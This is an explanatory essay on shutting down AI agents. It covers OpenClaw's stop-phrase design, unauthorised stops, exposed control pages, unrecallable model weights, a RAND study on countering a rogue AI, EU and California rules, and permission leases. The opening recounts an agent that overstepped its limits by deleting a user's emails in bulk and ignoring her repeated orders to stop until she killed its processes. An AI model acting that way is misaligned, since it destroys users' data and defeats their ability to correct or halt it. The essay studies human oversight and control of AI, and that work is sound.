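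The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue's screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept going, and one of its commands included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on that computer, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

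The evidence for this incident is Yue's own posts and screenshots. The Fortune column *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) and Krebs on Security both repeat her account without adding independent evidence. Yue had little reason to invent it, since she called it a "rookie mistake" and the post drew close to 10 million views.

The phone's connection seems to have worked throughout. The problem was more likely that OpenClaw did not recognise her messages as orders to stop. At the time, it stopped only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made around then, added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". The release notes for the version of 24 February, OpenClaw (2026), add "do not do that". These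 three phrases match Yue's three messages word for word. Neither document mentions her, but the match makes it very likely that the program had passed her messages to the model as ordinary conversation. If she had sent just "stop", it would probably have worked.

A stop word makes the program end the run without involving the model. Any other message is a request, which the model has to interpret along with the rest of the conversation. The current version normally delivers such a message after the model's latest commands have finished. If the program can't insert the message then, it holds it until the run ends, which is too late for an order to stop.

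People in a panic do not remember exact wording, so a longer list of stop phrases helps, but it also makes accidental stops more likely. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists 20 English phrases but no longer includes "wait", perhaps because people often type it without wanting the agent to abandon its work. A stop button would be clearer than any list. OpenClaw's web page for controlling the agent has one, but a chat app on a phone may not.

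When the owner stops a run, OpenClaw first cancels any waiting messages, because otherwise the next one would start a new run. It also stops any sub-agents that the run created. But the manual tells the owner to ask the agent to kill any commands left running in the background. This is a poor arrangement in an emergency, because the owner has to rely on the misbehaving agent.

People other than an agent's owner may also be able to send the stop command. OSV's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026), a security advisory published a week after Yue's post, describes a medium-severity flaw that let people without permission stop somebody else's agent. Poland's railway accepted the same weakness because a missed warning could kill people, but an email assistant has less need for a stop that anyone can use.

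Attackers can also take over the control channel. Krebs on Security reported that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, had warned on X that a quick search found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. An intruder there could change what the owner sees, so the agent might appear to be behaving normally. In a separate attack, a tampered update to the coding assistant Cline installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent, and people can't stop an agent they don't know is installed.

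### Models that nobody can recall

The strongest American models run on their developers' own servers, so the developers can refuse further requests. Other companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download, and then have no control channel to the copies. Suppose 10,000 people download a model that its developer later discovers is dangerous. If 99 percent delete it when asked, 100 copies remain, and anyone who has one can make more. Weights are just a file of numbers, so a developer can't build in an expiry mechanism like the valve that sank a drifting mine after an hour.

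Downloadable models also benefit their users. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep using it if the supplier goes bankrupt or the internet fails.

A government worried about a published model would have to deal with the computers that run it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues more generally that once dangerous systems exist, controls on training are less relevant and governance has to focus on inference, or running the models. Governing inference is easier for a large model that needs a data centre full of specialised chips than for a small one that fits on a laptop.

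### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research institute RAND, considered a much worse case, in which an AI outside human control has spread to computers around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. This has never happened. Vermeer took three options for countering such an AI, listed the conditions under which each would work, and used published research, without running experiments, to judge whether those conditions were realistic. He chose only options that could have global reach and that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice.

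The first was to detonate nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses. Vermeer calculated that strongly affecting a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Buildings weaken the pulse, and one with metal walls and no windows reduces it tenfold. The pulses might damage the power grid more than the computers. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

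The second was to shut down the internet, which somebody could attempt in several ways:

- **Routes.** The large networks that form the internet's backbone could all withdraw their routing announcements at once, as Facebook's name servers did by accident in 2021. The government would need to control nearly all of these networks, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Names.** Twelve organisations, nine of them with headquarters in the United States, run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns names into numerical addresses. Vermeer thought this might be the more practical target. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and software can use numerical addresses without the names.
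- **Cables and exchanges.** The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Vermeer considered a complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful time.

Even a successful network shutdown would only contain the AI. A program already running on a computer does not need the internet to continue, and if the computer also holds the model, the agent can keep making decisions. Cutting the network stops the agent from spreading or coordinating with other copies, but each copy continues what it was doing, and nobody can send it a new command remotely.

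The people trying to remove the AI would lose their connections too. Suppose a copy is running on a waterworks' computer and the specialist who could remove it is 300 km away. The specialist would normally connect remotely or send the staff a repair program, but now somebody has to drive to the waterworks with a disk. The staff may also struggle to reach the specialist by phone, because many calls travel over the same networks as internet traffic.

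Vermeer expected that shutting down the internet without preparation would cause massive economic harm and significant harm to people, because factories, banks, emergency services, traffic control and armed forces all use it. He did not quantify the damage.

Vermeer's third option was to fight the rogue AI with other software. One kind would spread across computers and use up the processing power the AI needed. Another would find the AI and delete it. He thought these programs were more likely to work than the other two options, but they are highly speculative. They would need enough independence to defeat the AI, and people might then lose control of them too.

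Vermeer concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one was most important. His pessimism about the tools comes partly from his assumption that a government would have to act alone, at short notice and on a global scale. Those conditions rule out the least damaging ways to stop the agents, such as cutting power to one data centre or separating one company's network from the rest. He wrote that such measures would probably be better than nuclear detonations if the government could identify specific targets.

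Identifying the targets may take a long time. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which people played American national security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who or what was behind the attack, as the officers in Omaha had to in 1961. Because the exercise was a simulation, it gives some idea of what officials might argue about but little evidence of how such an attack would unfold.

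### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires a stop function only for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions and policing. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, designers must make human oversight of these systems possible. The text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that the people in charge be able to interrupt the system with "a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

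A safe state can be hard to define for software. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices and then marks each one as paid. If somebody stops it between those two steps, the invoice still looks unpaid, and the agent may pay it again after a restart. A designer can prevent this by giving every payment a unique number, so that the bank rejects the duplicate and an operator could safely stop the agent at any moment.

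An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Even then, a personal email assistant like Yue's would probably not count as high-risk.

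In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown function for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions, but only those the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it focused on the size and cost of models rather than how people used them. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not require a shutdown function.

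SB 1047's shutdown requirement reasonably covered only copies under the developer's control, since developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers. But the more copies a developer gave away, the less a "full shutdown" would achieve. The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down models their customers ran on them. That would have covered some downloaded copies, but not those on people's own machines.

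A developer can also try to train a model to accept being shut down, but the model would still need to receive the order. Compaction could remove an instruction to wait for approval from the conversation, and even a very obedient model would then have no reason to wait. Training and a separate switch protect against different failures, so an agent needs both. Neither Article 14 nor SB 1047 specifies what a system should do if it loses contact with its overseers.

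### Permission that expires

Agents could instead work under leases, so that they stop unless somebody renews their permission. Some products already do something similar. Replit, a service for building software with AI, lets users queue instructions, but its agent works through the queue automatically only while the user has the project open on a computer or phone.

But many people want agents to work while they sleep, and an eight-hour job under a ten-minute lease would need 48 approvals. The owner would soon approve them without looking or give the agent permanent permission. A lease that the program renewed by itself would prove no more than an automatic heartbeat does.

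Time is also a poor measure of how much harm software can do. An agent that deletes ten emails a second can delete 6,000 within a ten-minute lease. A limit of 50 deletions would stop the deletions after five seconds, until the owner checked what was deleted and approved another 50. The agent could still read and sort emails all night, since those actions are easy to undo.

The program or the mail service has to enforce such a limit. Yue's instruction to wait for approval was part of the conversation, where compaction could remove it. If the mail service had required her approval for each deletion, the agent could not have deleted messages without it, even after losing the instruction.

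Leases also create a new way for many agents to fail together. If all of a company's agents renew their permission through one service, an outage there stops them all, and they all request new leases when it returns. A surge of such requests is how Amazon's servers got stuck in October 2025. The company can spread out the renewals and let each agent finish its current item before pausing, but it should still expect to lose some work whenever the service fails.

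How much work an owner should be willing to lose depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can transfer money should probably stop within minutes of losing contact with its owner. One that monitors the temperature of a hospital's vaccine fridges and can only send alerts could be allowed to run for a month without contact, because the worst it can do unsupervised is wake someone with a false alarm.
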